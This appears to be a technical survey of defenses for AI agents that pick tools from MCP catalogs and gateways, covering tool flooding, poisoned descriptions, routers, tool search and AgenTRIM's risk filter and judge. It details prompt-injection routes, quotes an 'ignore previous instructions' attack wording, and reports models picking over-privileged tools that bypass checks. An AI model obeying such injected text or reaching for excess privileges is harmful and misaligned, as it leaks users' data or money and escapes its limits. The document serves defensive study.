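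Retrieving a longer list of tools is still a poor remedy. An attacker can publish twice as many tools more easily than an agent can read twice as many descriptions, and any added description may be poisoned. Controlling which tools enter the catalog makes more sense.

*ToolFlood* assumes the attacker can publish up to hundreds of tools, and names the official MCP Registry, Smithery, Glama, mcp.so and OpenAI's GPT Store as places where this is realistic. A free GitHub account or a cheap domain is enough to publish there, and the operators usually act on abuse only after an agent has used the tool. The threat model excludes catalogs that a company vets. An agent that searches only a dozen servers its user has chosen is much less exposed, though any of those servers could still list a hundred tools of its own.

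### Limits per publisher and more varied lists

Jawad and Brunel tested six defenses with 100 malicious tools, five places on the list and GPT-4o as the model:

| Defense | Malicious tool chosen | All five places filled |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.8% | 89.4% |
| Classifier that looks for injected instructions | 84.8% | 89.4% |
| Word matching added to the similarity score | 84.2% | 85.6% |
| Removing near-duplicates | 83.6% | 74.6% |
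| Favoring variety | 74.6% | 40.2% |
| Favoring publishers with a good reputation | 68.8% | 56.2% |
| At most two tools per publisher | 41.4% | 0% |

The classifier found nothing because the descriptions contain no instructions. Removing near-duplicates did little because the malicious tools differ from one another.

To favor variety, the software picks tools one at a time and marks down those that resemble tools already on the list. This more than halved the rate of full domination, but the model still chose a malicious tool for three requests in four. The defense gets legitimate tools back onto the list but doesn't help the model identify them. In one example, a user wanted to track their learning progress, and malicious tools initially held the top four places. The defense removed three of them, but the fourth was still ranked first.

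The limit of two tools per publisher worked best, but all the malicious tools in the test came from one account. An attacker with three accounts could fill all five places again. In general, with *k* places and at most *m* tools per publisher, an attacker needs *k*/*m* accounts, rounded up. The protection therefore depends on how hard it is to open more accounts, and Jawad and Brunel recommend the limit only where publisher identities are hard to fake.

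A limit per publisher can also exclude tools that honest users need. An agent that has to search a mailbox, read a message and reply may need three tools from the same email provider. The limit also forces a list of ten tools to come from at least five publishers. With the 1% chance per server assumed earlier, this raises the risk from 1% for a single publisher to about 5%. The limit makes sense for an open catalog, where flooding is the bigger danger, but less so for a small set of trusted servers.

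### Vetting publishers

Vetting addresses the weakness of the limit by making each account harder to obtain. The reputation score in the table is a mild form of vetting. It probably did better in the test than it would in practice, because every legitimate tool in the test had a perfect score. In a real catalog, a new, honest publisher would start with little reputation, and a patient attacker could build some up.

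Verifying a tool's publisher doesn't control what the tool's description says, so a verified publisher can aim tools at likely requests just as an anonymous one can. Attackers can also take over verified accounts. Jawad and Brunel cite two incidents at npm, the main catalog of JavaScript packages. In September 2025, a worm used stolen credentials to publish malicious versions of more than 500 packages under their real names. In May 2026, attackers took over the TanStack project's release process and published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages, all with valid proof of origin. These cases don't show how often such takeovers happen. One stolen account would not be enough to fill a list that limits the number of tools per publisher, so verification and a per-publisher limit work better together than either does alone.

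The agent also has to identify each tool's publisher. *When Tool Names Are Not Identities* (2026), which tested five model-based clients, treats a tool as authority tied to a particular provider, not just as a name and a description. Without that tie, an impostor can benefit from the trust a vetted publisher has earned.

*ProbeID* proposes checking how tools behave instead. The software sends test inputs to every candidate tool and compares the replies with ones it recorded from the trusted tool. This should expose a tool that does nothing, like those in the ToolFlood experiment, but it wouldn't expose one that answers correctly while stealing data, the kind Dai and colleagues describe.

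### Trusted descriptions

All these attacks depend on the publisher writing the text that the selector reads, so another defense is to have someone else write it. Sneh and colleagues tried a simple version by having the agent's own model rewrite every description in neutral language. On DeepSeek's model, this cut the favored tool's share of requests from 81.6% to 48.6%, still more than twice its fair share. When the attacker prepared for the rewriting, the share rose to 59.7%. The defense also left the tools' names unchanged, and names can sway the choice too. In one of their tests, a model treated two tools very differently even though they were identical except for the number at the end of their names.

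A stricter approach ignores the publisher's text. According to *Weighing the Envelope* (2026), TRUSTDESC generates each tool's description from its code. This should work well against exaggeration. It should also make flooding harder, because a tool that does nothing would get a description that matches no request, and the attacker would have to write working software for each kind of task. But an accurate description of a working weather tool is still close to every weather request, so an attacker willing to publish many working tools could fill the list. The approach also requires access to the code, which the operator of a remote MCP server can keep private.

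## Routers and tool search in MCP gateways

Even if its catalog contains no deceptive entries, an MCP gateway has to decide when an agent gets its tools. It can use a router, which is a model or search index that reads the user's request and fixes a short list of tools before the agent starts. Or it can give the agent a tool for searching the catalog, so that the agent can load more tools as it works.

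For a request to summarize an email, a good router would give the agent only `read_email`. An agent with tool search would start with no mail tools, search for one that reads email, and load it, so it would end up with the same short list. But if the email contains an instruction to forward the user's messages, the agent with tool search can look up `send_email`, while the router's agent can't get it because its list is fixed.

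### Deferred loading

Anthropic released its tool search in November 2025. According to Anthropic's *Tool search tool*, it works like this:

1. The developer sends every tool definition with each request and marks most of them for deferred loading. A request can include up to 10,000 deferred tools.
2. Claude's context starts with only the search tool and the unmarked tools.
3. When Claude needs something else, it searches the names, descriptions and parameters of the deferred tools, either with a text pattern or by shared words.
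4. Anthropic's server finds up to five matching tools and inserts their full schemas into the conversation.
5. Claude calls one of them, and the developer's software runs it. Claude can use any tool it has found in later turns without searching again.

Tool search is meant to save tokens and improve accuracy. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* reports that it cuts token use by 85% while keeping the full tool library available. In internal tests with large libraries, accuracy rose from 49% to 74% for Claude Opus 4 and from 79.5% to 88.1% for Opus 4.5. Developers with thousands of tools want full access, but it also means that a hijacked agent can still reach every tool.

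Anthropic states that deferral controls what enters the context window, not what the developer sends. A search returns five results by default, but Claude can ask for up to 10,000. The documentation doesn't describe any block on calls to tools that Claude hasn't found. Strict mode, which forces calls to fit the developer's schemas, doesn't seem to block these calls either, because it builds its rules from the full list of tools.

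A developer who wants an agent to call only the tools it can see has to record which tools each search returns and refuse calls to any others. Even then, a hijacked agent can add `send_email` to the record by searching for it. The firm limit is the tool list in the request, because a search can't load a tool the developer didn't send.

Deferral does better against poisoned descriptions because the model reads nothing from a tool it hasn't found, not even a short summary like the ones Tool Attention keeps in the prompt. But when a search finds a poisoned tool, its schema arrives just before Claude chooses its next step, as an injection in a tool's output does. Late loading might therefore make the poisoned description more effective, though this is a guess worth testing.

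OpenAI offers a similar feature for GPT-5.4 and later models. If a developer defers individual functions, deferral mostly hides the parameters. The model still sees each function's name and description, including any malicious instructions in the description. Grouping the functions by subject or MCP server hides more, because the model sees only the group's name and description until it loads functions from the group.

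OpenAI states more clearly than Anthropic that a tool isn't available for the model to call until it has been loaded, but the developer's program should still check each call. OpenAI also lets the developer's application run the search. The model describes what it needs, and the application decides which tools to return. If a task only involves reading, a gateway could use this to withhold tools that send data, whatever the model asks for.

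Several coding agents now also defer tools. *Harness Engineering* (2026), which examines the source code of eleven agents, found the practice only in Claude Code in April 2026 but in several others by July. OpenAI's Codex defers tools from MCP servers by default. Hermes, an agent from Nous Research, replaces its MCP and plugin tools with three tools for searching, describing and calling them, but only when the schemas would fill more than 10% of the context window. Because this threshold depends only on the schemas' length, a short list of risky tools, such as payment tools, would stay fully visible.

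Deferral can also depend on where the model runs. Anthropic's software kit for building agents has an "always on" setting for tool search, but a Microsoft Foundry deployment hosted on Azure still loads every tool definition at the start. A company that relied on deferral to keep untrusted descriptions away from the model would lose that protection if it moved to such a deployment.

*Parallax* (2026), a proposed security design for agents, lets an agent call only the tools it has loaded. The agent starts with a single tool, which loads groups of other tools. However, the agent chooses the groups itself, and the system's security check doesn't apply to loading because loading doesn't execute anything. An injection could get the agent to load the email tools, and then only the check on the call to send an email could stop the attack.

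### PayPal's gateway

*Hybrid Semantic Tool Discovery for Enterprise MCP Gateway* (Saha, Wang and Manoharan, 2026) describes SCOUT, a PayPal system that puts tool search in the gateway so that it works with any MCP client. The catalog has more than 2,000 tools, but the client receives only two, `tool_search` and `execute_tool`. The agent describes its task to `tool_search` and gets back five schemas by default, or up to 20 if it asks. It then passes a tool's name and arguments to `execute_tool`, which forwards the call to the right server.

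The search ranks tools once by shared words and once by embedding similarity, then combines the two rankings:

score = 1 / (60 + word rank) + 1 / (60 + embedding rank)

A tool that ranks second by word matching and tenth by embedding scores 1/62 + 1/70, or about 0.030. A tool that ranks first in one ranking and doesn't appear in the other scores 1/61, or about 0.016. The formula favors tools that do reasonably well on both measures. This is unlikely to hinder an attacker, who can write a description with both the right words and the right meaning. In the ToolFlood experiments, adding word matching barely reduced the attack's success.

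SCOUT limits which tools the agent loads but apparently not which ones it can call. The agent is supposed to use only names that a search has returned, but this rule is an instruction in the tools' descriptions ("Never guess a tool name."), and Saha and colleagues describe no code in `execute_tool` that enforces it. Without such a check, an injection could bypass the search by supplying the exact names of a tool and its server, and the gateway would forward the call if the user had access to that server.

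Routing every call through `execute_tool` also makes other checks harder. A client that asks the user to approve tools by name would show `execute_tool` each time, and a user who chose to always allow it might be approving the whole catalog. The tool name in the new MCP header would also be `execute_tool`, so a filter would have to read the arguments to identify the tool the agent is trying to call.

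Three other design choices favor convenience over protection:

- By default, a search covers all active servers. A narrower setting covers only the servers the user has added, but the model chooses between them unless the operator removes the option.
- If the search index is missing, the gateway sends the client the full tool list. This never happened in the 24 hours that Saha and colleagues report, but during an outage the agent would read every description.
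- A scheduled job runs every 15 minutes and loads changed tool descriptions without manual review. An administrator approves each server at the start, but a later rug pull could reach agents within minutes.

The risk is lower than in a public marketplace because the servers are PayPal's own. Saha and colleagues report no security tests.

They do report a large reduction in schema tokens, from 140,200 to 1,300. The lower figure seems to cover only the two starting tools, since the five schemas from a typical search add about 2,500 tokens. The reduction is still about 97% when both are counted.

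### Rai's four gateways

Neither Anthropic nor PayPal compares tool search with a router. *Beyond Plain MCP* (Rai, 2026) comes closest to a direct comparison, but its comparison also involves code mode, another way to save tokens. In code mode, the agent writes a script that calls the tools, a sandbox runs the script, and the model reads only the final output. For example, a script can total 2,000 expense records without the model reading any of them.

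This can shrink the injection surface, because malicious text in a record doesn't reach the model unless the script prints it. But a script can make many calls before the model or the user sees a result. Rai cites a 2026 study by Felendler and colleagues that found that the savings came with a larger attack surface.

Rai, an independent researcher, built a simulated workplace with 12 servers and 42 tools for jobs such as billing, support and scheduling. The main test used 119 tasks generated from 21 templates and judged success by the final state of the simulated systems, not by what the agent wrote. Rai fixed the test plan in advance and ran three open-weight models through four versions of the same gateway:

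| Gateway | How the agent gets tools | Qwen3.8-27B | Gemma-4-26B | Nemotron-3-Nano |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain MCP | All 42 schemas | 85.7% | 86.6% | 36.1% |
| Router | A chosen subset | 82.4% | 86.6% | 56.3% |
| Code mode | The agent searches, then writes a script | 99.2% | 89.1% | 55.5% |
| Router and code mode | A chosen subset, then a script | 98.3% | 93.3% | 67.2% |

The router in these tests was a small model that Rai had trained for the job. An embedding search first picked 30 candidate tools, and the router then judged, one tool at a time, whether the task needed it. The router exposed an average of 2.6 tools and included every necessary tool in 116 of 119 tasks.

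With ordinary tool calls, the router lowered Qwen's task success by 3.3 points, left Gemma's unchanged and raised Nemotron's by 20.2 points. AgentDojo's tool filter, by contrast, reduced benign utility by 13 to 21 points in most of its newer tests. Rai's router was tested under easier conditions, since its training tasks followed much the same patterns as the test tasks. When another model reworded the development tasks, the share of tasks for which the router included every needed tool fell from 100% to 96.4%.

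Rai expected a router in front of code mode to beat code mode alone. The main measure was task success minus small penalties for tokens and time. The difference on this measure was not statistically significant for any model, even after Rai doubled the number of tasks to 238. With the router, the success rate over all 238 tasks went from 99.6% to 98.3% for Qwen, from 87.8% to 94.5% for Gemma and from 52.9% to 67.6% for Nemotron.

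A tie is good news for someone who wants a router for security, because it means an agent can work with two or three tools with little loss in performance. However, the sample is too small to rule out a modest loss. Rai estimated that detecting a two-point difference would take about 300 tasks.

Gemma and Nemotron gained much more from short notes on what each tool returns. Without the notes, success in code mode fell from 89.1% to 66.4% for Gemma and from 55.5% to 16.0% for Nemotron. Rai wrote the notes by hand, but a gateway that took them from third-party servers would give attackers another field to poison.

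### Missing tools in large catalogs

The router became less accurate as the catalog grew. When Rai added up to 1,958 real tools as distractors, recall fell to 0.65 with 200 tools in the catalog and 0.44 with 2,000. Recall here seems to be the share of tasks for which the router's list included every necessary tool. The embedding search caused the drop by leaving necessary tools out of the 30 candidates from which the router chooses.

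Task success nevertheless held up in a small test with Qwen and ten tasks at each size:

| Tools in the catalog | Plain MCP | Code mode | Router and code mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| 200 | 80% | 100% | 100% |
| 2,000 | 0% | 90% | 90% |

Plain MCP failed completely at 2,000 tools because the schemas didn't fit in the model's context. The router scored 90% because the agent has a fallback when the router's list isn't enough. Without it, the router's recall of 0.44 would leave more than half of the tasks without a tool they need. The agent first tries again in code mode, where it can search the full catalog. If that fails too, it returns to ordinary calls and may ask for more tools twice.

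About half of the successes at 2,000 tools therefore probably depended on the fallback. The 90% is for an agent that could reach the whole catalog, not just the router's three or so choices. An earlier version with no limit on requests for more tools completed only 40% of the tasks and used an average of 370,000 tokens on each, because every request added more long schemas to the context.

Recall also declines with catalog size on other benchmarks. In *ToolSearcher* (2026), a single search found 49.1% of the needed tools in a catalog of 4,000 and 45.4% in one of 8,000. Letting the agent search as it works improved recall at both sizes. A model trained with Search-R1, a method for teaching models to search in several steps, found 69.5% and 63.8%.

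PayPal's results look much better. Saha and colleagues found a correct tool among SCOUT's first five results for 43 of 45 test requests (95.6%), in a catalog of about 2,000 tools. (They also report that a correct tool ranked first for 84.8% of requests, but this must be wrong, because it is higher than the figure for either of the two groups of requests it combines.) But most of PayPal's test requests describe a single action, such as creating a Jira ticket, and finding one suitable tool counts as a success.

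*Completeness and Cost of Retrieval Structures for Multi-Tool Requests in LLM Agents* (2026) uses a stricter measure, completeness, which counts a request as successful only if the list includes every tool it needs. This matters because 97 of the 103 tasks it takes from MCP-Bench, a benchmark built on real MCP servers, need several tools. Even among tasks that use only one server, the median task needs six. A search with an independent 95.6% chance of finding each of six tools would find all six only 0.956⁶ ≈ 76% of the time, and a list limited to five tools could not include them all.

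Returning more search results loads more of the tools a request needs, but also more that it doesn't need. *Semantic Tool Discovery for Large Language Models* (2026) tested 140 requests on a catalog of 121 tools. Going from one result to ten raised recall from 31.5% to 90.6%, but the share of results that were relevant fell from 92.1% to 26.5%. With ten tools loaded, about seven were unnecessary, and an attacker could try to use any of them through prompt injection.

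### Rai's security pilot

Rai also ran a small security test in which tool outputs contained injected instructions. Qwen was the only agent, and there were 108 runs for each of three gateways:

| Gateway | Successful attacks | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Plain MCP | 16 of 108 | 14.8% |
| Code mode | 10 of 108 | 9.3% |
| Router and code mode | 0 of 108 | 0% |

The difference between plain MCP and code mode could easily be chance. Rai attributes the zero result mainly to the agent seeing only about 2.4 tools, so it usually couldn't call the one the attacker needed. AgentDojo's filter works the same way. The pilot didn't report results for a router with ordinary calls, so it doesn't show how much protection the router would give without code mode.

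Attacks could still succeed occasionally even though none did in 108 runs. If the runs were independent and the true success rate were 2.7%, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing no successes. But the runs weren't independent, because they covered only six tasks. In the extreme case where every run of a task had the same outcome, there would be only six independent results, and seeing no successes among them would be compatible with a success rate of almost 40%.

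The attacks were also weak. Rai wrote them, and only one style of injection worked even against plain MCP. It's possible that none of the six tasks was the kind where the tools needed for the user's task are enough to carry out the attack, which make up 17% of the cases in AgentDojo. The pilot suggests that the mechanism works in a gateway, but a company shouldn't expect the same rate of zero.

### A poisoned description aimed at the router

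In a separate test, Rai added one malicious tool to the catalog, whose description included an order to select it for every task. A general-purpose language model used as the router exposed the tool in all 39 tasks. It never exposed the tool when the order was replaced with either of two softer wordings.

The trained router, which scores each tool separately, exposed the tool with the blunt wording in 62% of tasks. The same small model did so in 69% before Rai trained it, a difference too small to mean much with 39 tasks. Scoring tools one at a time therefore helped, but the attacker's tool was still on the list in most tasks. Rai measured only exposure, not whether the agent then called the tool or followed its description.

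All 39 tasks tested the same crude one-sentence description, so the perfect score is evidence only about that description. A scanner that looks for commands in descriptions would probably catch it. The two failures aren't reassuring either, because Rai didn't tune them. ToolHijacker's descriptions would be a harder test for both kinds of router. Rai concludes that no system should treat a router's choice as permission to use a tool.

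Tool search has a similar weakness. Anthropic advises developers to put common keywords in tool descriptions so that searches find their tools, and an attacker can follow the same advice. Because a search returns five results by default, an attacker who adds many malicious tools, as in the ToolFlood experiments, could also fill all five.

### Requests for more tools

A router chooses tools before the agent reads any outside data, but a fallback that lets the agent request more tools later can undo that advantage. Suppose the router gives the agent only `read_email`, and the email contains a false note that a proper summary has to go to an archive address and that the agent should request a tool for sending mail. If the agent follows the note, it requests more tools, the gateway searches the full catalog and returns `send_email`, and the agent sends the message, all without any component malfunctioning.

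With tool search, the attacker doesn't need the agent to report a problem, because searching is a normal part of its work. The injected text can give the agent the exact words to search for, so the attacker doesn't have to influence the ranking either.

Rai doesn't report whether the fallback was active during the security pilot. If it was off, the pilot's zero applies to a fixed list, while the 90% task success at 2,000 tools applies to a different, more open system. If it was on, the agent may hardly have used it, since Rai's router rarely missed a tool in the 42-tool catalog, and in the main test Qwen reached the last stage of the fallback in only 1.7% of runs. Rai also doesn't describe any injection that told the agent to ask for more tools. Either way, the pilot provides no evidence that a router with a fallback can withstand an attack on the fallback.

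Limiting the number of requests doesn't solve this. Rai's limit of two stopped the agent from wasting tokens, but an attacker may need only one extra tool. Removing the fallback would stop attackers from getting extra tools this way, but with 2,000 tools, more than half of the tasks would lack a tool they need. Legitimate tasks like AgentDojo's to-do list would also fail. The gateway receives the same request for a sending tool whether the user's list or an attacker's email prompted it.

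In a safer fallback, the agent could report only that its list is too short, without naming the tool it wants, and the router could choose a longer list from the user's original request. The attacker could still trigger the expansion but couldn't choose which tools it adds. This would work badly when the next-best match is dangerous, and `send_email` is a close match for almost any request about email. The gateway could instead let the fallback add tools that only read the user's own data, and ask the user before adding one that sends or deletes data or makes payments.

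## Exposing tools step by step according to risk: AgenTRIM

A gateway that holds back tools that send, delete or pay must decide when to release them. AgenTRIM, which Fujitsu's research laboratories published in January 2026, makes this decision at every step of a task. It keeps low-risk tools available, but makes a high-risk tool callable only when the agent proposes to use it, and requires a second model to approve the call. Betser and colleagues report that AgenTRIM cut attack success on AgentDojo from 24.3% to 2.3% and that the agent completed more user tasks. But the agent's own proposals determine which high-risk tools become callable, so if an injection has taken over the agent, most of the protection has to come from the second model.

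### The tool inventory

Before deployment, AgenTRIM works out which tools the agent has:

1. A program scans the agent's code and configuration files for tool definitions.
2. For each candidate tool, a language model writes a request that should make the agent use it. AgenTRIM runs the agent on that request and checks the log to see whether the tool ran.
3. A model suggests other tools that such an agent might have, and AgenTRIM tests those in the same way.
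4. A model writes a one-sentence description of each confirmed tool, based on the inputs and outputs in the log.
5. A model labels each tool. Tools that can change something outside the agent are high-risk, and tools that only read are low-risk.

Betser and colleagues tested the inventory on 500 agent configurations, each with tools drawn at random from a pool of 20. Every tool the inventory listed was real (precision 1.0), and it missed 0.3% of the agents' tools (recall 0.997). The precision depended on running the tools, because the code scan alone listed about 3.5 nonexistent tools for every real one.

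The scan had complete code in this test. To imitate outdated code, the researchers also removed 10 of an agent's 20 tools from the scan's results. The search in step 3 then raised recall only from 50% to 60%, so AgenTRIM could easily miss a tool that a remote MCP server adds later. Missing a tool should reduce the number of tasks the agent completes but not its security, because AgenTRIM permits only tools on the inventory.

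### The rule for each step

At the start of a step, the agent proposes tool calls but doesn't run them yet. If *L* is the set of low-risk tools, *H* the set of high-risk tools and *S* the set of tools the agent proposes, the set *T* of tools it may call in that step is:

- *T* = *L* if *S* ⊆ *L* (it proposes only low-risk tools)
- *T* = *S* if *S* ⊆ *H* (it proposes only high-risk tools)
- *T* = *L* otherwise (it proposes both kinds)

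For example, an agent that proposes to search and parse some text can call any low-risk tool. If it proposes to write a file, it can call only the tool for writing files. If it proposes both in the same step, it can call only the low-risk tools and has to write the file in a later step. The agent can therefore call a high-risk tool only in a step where it proposes no low-risk ones.

AgenTRIM limits which tools an agent can call more than which tools it can see. An agent can't propose a tool it doesn't know about, so the high-risk tools presumably have to be visible when it proposes one. All the low-risk tools stay available while the agent reads, which would use a lot of context in a catalog of hundreds of tools. AgenTRIM protects against poisoned tool descriptions by rewriting them rather than hiding them.

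Choosing tools at each step lets the agent handle requests like AgentDojo's to-do list, where a filter that chooses in advance fails. But an injection can also influence which tools the agent proposes. An agent that has read a malicious email may itself propose `send_email`, and the rule then makes that tool callable.

Betser and colleagues justify the rule by assuming that an agent with fewer tools can't be at greater risk. This is reasonable for a fixed attack, but it doesn't account for who chose the tools. Under this assumption, an agent that can call only `send_money` is at no greater risk than one that can call every tool, even if the attacker needs only `send_money`.

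### The judge and the status summary

The second model, which Betser and colleagues call the high-risk judge, decides whether each proposed high-risk call may run. It is prompted to reject calls that seem injected, unrelated, redundant, unsafe or inconsistent with the progress of the task. The software records each rejection in the agent's context to discourage the agent from trying the call again.

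The judge receives only the proposed call, with its arguments, and a summary of the task's status, not the agent's reasoning. At the start, the status is the user's request. After each step, another model, the status manager, reads the request, the calls so far and their outputs, and decides whether the task is complete. If it isn't, the manager writes a new summary of what the agent has done and which actions are ready to perform. From then on, the judge receives this summary instead of the original request.

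### A hidden payment instruction

Betser and colleagues illustrate the system with an AgentDojo case in which text hidden in a file tells a banking agent to send money to an attacker. The undefended agent sends the money. They write that AgenTRIM filters out `send_money` and the attack fails.

A task that Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ajar*, take from the same environment can show the stages in more detail. The user asks the agent to read a landlord's notice and adjust the rent. The notice says that the rent will rise by 100, and the account has a standing order for 1,100, listed as transaction 7. If the notice also contained the hidden payment instruction, AgenTRIM should work like this:

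1. The agent proposes `read_file`. This is a low-risk tool, so all low-risk tools become callable and `send_money` doesn't.
2. The agent reads the notice and the hidden instruction. If it tries to send money now, the software refuses.
3. The agent looks up the standing order with another low-risk tool.
4. The status manager writes that the agent has read the notice and that transaction 7 should change to 1,200. Its prompt tells it to leave out instructions hidden in files.
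5. If the agent now proposes `send_money` and nothing else, the rule makes that tool callable. The judge compares the call with the status, finds no such payment there and rejects it.
6. The agent proposes `update_scheduled_transaction` for transaction 7. The rule makes this tool callable, the judge approves the call, and the rent changes.

The filter stops the attack in step 2, but only the judge stops it in step 5. If the agent proposed `send_money` together with a low-risk tool, the rule would hold back the payment, but the agent could propose `send_money` alone in the next step.

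The judge also has to read the arguments. Sharma and colleagues point out that one of AgentDojo's injections for this task also uses `update_scheduled_transaction`, but to redirect transaction 6, a Spotify subscription, to the attacker's account. A rule based on tool names can't distinguish this call from the rent change.

### Hostile text in the status summary

The status manager reads raw tool outputs, so an injection can reach it. Under its prompt, instructions in those outputs are untrusted unless the user named their source as a list of tasks. This should catch a crude order to send money, but the same prompt requires every relevant detail, including names, addresses and amounts.

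An attacker can therefore write false data instead of an instruction. If a bill contains the attacker's account number in place of the supplier's, a faithful summary will list the bill as ready to pay to that account. The payment will match the status exactly, so even a perfect judge couldn't detect the problem from this information.

An attacker can also get text to the judge by putting instructions in the name of a file, contact or chat channel. The status manager has to copy such a name exactly and add a warning, and the judge's prompt tells it to ignore the instructions. Both safeguards depend on a model following its prompt while it reads hostile text, as the undefended agent must. They may still work better than that agent does, because each model has a narrower job and the judge sees much less hostile text.

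The judge would be harder to mislead if it always received the user's original request along with the summary. It could then detect an action the user never asked for, though it still couldn't tell which account number on a bill was right.

### Separating the filter from the judge

Betser and colleagues tested AgenTRIM without the judge, without the status manager and without either. Attacks succeeded more often each time, and removing the status manager also caused a large drop in completed tasks. They conclude that the filter, the status manager and the judge are all necessary. However, every version kept the filter, so the experiment shows only that the other two parts help when the filter is present. A version with the judge and no filter would show what the filter adds.

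An experiment with the risk labels goes a little further toward separating the filter's effect from the judge's. Attack success rose sharply when every tool was labeled low-risk, but this turns off both the filter and the judge, because the judge checks only high-risk calls. As the researchers labeled more tools high-risk, both attack success and utility fell steadily. When every tool is labeled high-risk, the agent can call whatever it proposes and the judge checks every call. The low attack success in that case suggests that the judge provides much of the protection, although an agent that gets less done also has fewer chances to carry out an attack.

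Shavit did test a list of permitted tools separately from further checks, by replaying AgentDojo logs. The list alone left an attack success rate of 9.6% at the harmful step, and the full system left 2.0%. This also suggests that checking individual calls adds a lot of protection. But Shavit's list comes from a plan made before the agent reads outside data, so AgenTRIM's filter alone would probably leave a rate higher than 9.6%.

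Attack success rates can't establish how reliable AgenTRIM's judge is either. Sharma and colleagues argue that if a model ignores an injection, it never proposes the attacker's call, so the test doesn't show whether the defense would have allowed it. Their tool presents such calls directly to the defense at each point in a task. They tested five defenses this way, but not AgenTRIM. Testing AgenTRIM's judge this way would measure its reliability regardless of how readily GPT-4o follows injections.

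### Results on AgentDojo

Betser and colleagues ran AgenTRIM, the undefended agent and AgentDojo's four original defenses on the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, and averaged five runs. Under the important-message attack, the results were:

| Environment | Attack success: no defense | Attack success: tool filter | Attack success: AgenTRIM | Benign utility: no defense | Benign utility: tool filter | Benign utility: AgenTRIM |
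|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 13.4% | 1.6% | 0% | 61.5% | 50.5% | 76.5% |
| Travel | 6.6% | 4.6% | 0% | 74.0% | 78.0% | 73.0% |
| Banking | 36.5% | 11.4% | 0.9% | 78.7% | 70.0% | 80.0% |
| Slack | 56.4% | 4.0% | 12.7% | 80.8% | 66.2% | 80.0% |
| Total | 24.3% | 4.6% | 2.3% | 71.1% | 62.8% | 77.1% |

The banking result is the most impressive because the filter performs worst on banking. Unlike the filter, AgenTRIM's judge can inspect each call's arguments.

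In the Slack environment, AgenTRIM let through about three times as many attacks as the filter. Most of these came from one injection, an instruction to visit a certain website. AgenTRIM labels the tool for fetching web pages as low-risk, so the tool stays available while the agent reads, and the judge never checks it. The injection succeeded in about half of the 21 tasks. Betser and colleagues put the success rate for all other attack cases combined at 0.5% to 0.8%.

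The AgenTRIM paper notes that organizations can change the labels, for example to protect medical records. The label for the tool that requests web pages seems wrong even as a default, because the requested address can leak data. If the tool were labeled high-risk, every page request would go to the judge, and the agent would probably complete fewer tasks.

AgenTRIM also did better overall than the filter on each of the other attack wordings:

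| Attack | Attack success: no defense | Attack success: tool filter | Attack success: AgenTRIM | Utility under attack: AgenTRIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct instruction | 3.2% | 0.8% | 0.2% | 71.2% |
| "Ignore previous instructions" | 3.7% | 0.5% | 0.2% | 67.6% |
| Fake system message | 4.3% | 0.9% | 0.8% | 72.2% |
| Instruction that uses knowledge of the tools | 18.4% | 3.9% | 1.9% | 68.5% |
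| Important message | 24.3% | 4.6% | 2.3% | 69.2% |

The first three attacks rarely work on this version of GPT-4o even without a defense, so the last two are more useful tests. None of the five was written to fool the status manager or the judge.

The six-point gain in benign utility probably doesn't come from restricting tools. One AgentDojo defense repeats the user's request after each tool call without restricting any tools, and it reached 78.5%, slightly more than AgenTRIM. Betser and colleagues often saw the undefended agent call the same tool repeatedly. The status summary may reduce this, since it shows the agent what remains to be done and its prompt includes an instruction to add a note when the agent seems stuck. Utility falls sharply without the status manager, which fits this explanation.

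Two other models gave similar results. Under the important-message attack, AgenTRIM lowered attack success from 35.9% to 2.9% on GPT-4o-mini and from 49.2% to 4.3% on Llama 3.3 70B. Benign utility fell by 1.4 points on GPT-4o-mini and rose by 2.1 on Llama. GPT-4o was the judge in both tests, so neither shows how well a weaker judge would do. The extra model calls increased the time per task from 4.92 to 8.84 seconds and roughly doubled the cost.

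The comparison with newer defenses is much weaker than the one with the filter. Betser and colleagues took the numbers for MELON, Progent, CaMeL and AgentArmor from the defenses' own papers or from other papers that repeated them. The undefended agents in those papers had widely different attack success rates, including 51% for MELON, 39.9% for Progent and 17% for AgentArmor. A defense that starts from 51% has more attacks to stop than one that starts from 24.3%, so we can't rank the systems by their final rates. Betser and colleagues ran MELON themselves and got slightly lower results than its paper reports, but they used the published ones.

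### Malicious tool descriptions

AgenTRIM replaces the publisher's description of each tool with one based on what the tool did when it ran. Unlike TRUSTDESC, it doesn't need the tool's code to do this.

One test put false instructions in the descriptions of mathematical tools, such as an order to search the web for information about explosives before factoring a number. These attacks succeeded roughly 60% to 75% of the time on agents built with the AutoGen framework. None succeeded after AgenTRIM rewrote the descriptions, because the new ones included only each tool's inputs and outputs.

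In another test, a malicious tool's description praised the tool instead of giving the agent instructions. The agent could choose between this tool and five harmless ones that did the same job, such as reporting the weather. Rewriting all six descriptions brought the malicious tool's share of selections down toward one in six, the rate expected by chance, but the agent could still choose it.

The test also exposes a limit of the inventory. The malicious weather tool secretly copied a protected system file, but AgenTRIM described the tool only as retrieving weather information because the log of inputs and outputs showed no sign of the theft. The labeling model would probably rate such a tool low-risk for the same reason, which would make it available in every reading step without a check by the judge. "Verified" here means that a tool exists and does what it appears to do, but the tool may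 also do other things.

The model that writes the new descriptions also reads an example of each tool's output, which the tool's publisher controls. A malicious publisher could make the tool return text meant to influence its new description. The tests covered only attacks in the original descriptions, so they don't show whether this would work.

### Telling the agent to prefer weaker tools

AgenTRIM needs an inventory, several extra prompts and a judge. A much simpler alternative is to tell the agent to use the least powerful tool that will do the job. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models choose that tool with and without the instruction.

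Their benchmark, ToolPrivBench, has 544 scenarios, each with three standard tools and three that have more authority than the task needs. In one scenario, the agent has to change an employee's manager, either through the normal personnel system or by writing directly to the employee database and bypassing that system's checks. Any of the six tools can complete the task alone, but each standard tool returns a temporary error on its first call. The agent has five turns, and the main measure is how often it uses a high-privilege tool before trying all three standard ones.

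Six of the eleven models did this in more than 30% of scenarios. Rates ranged from 2.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 64.9% for Qwen3-8B. Some models did so mainly after errors. GPT-5.2 chose a high-privilege tool immediately in only 5 scenarios, but in 13 it chose one after one standard tool had failed, and in 35 after two had failed. A malicious server might exploit this by returning errors until the agent uses a more powerful tool, though Yang and colleagues didn't test that.

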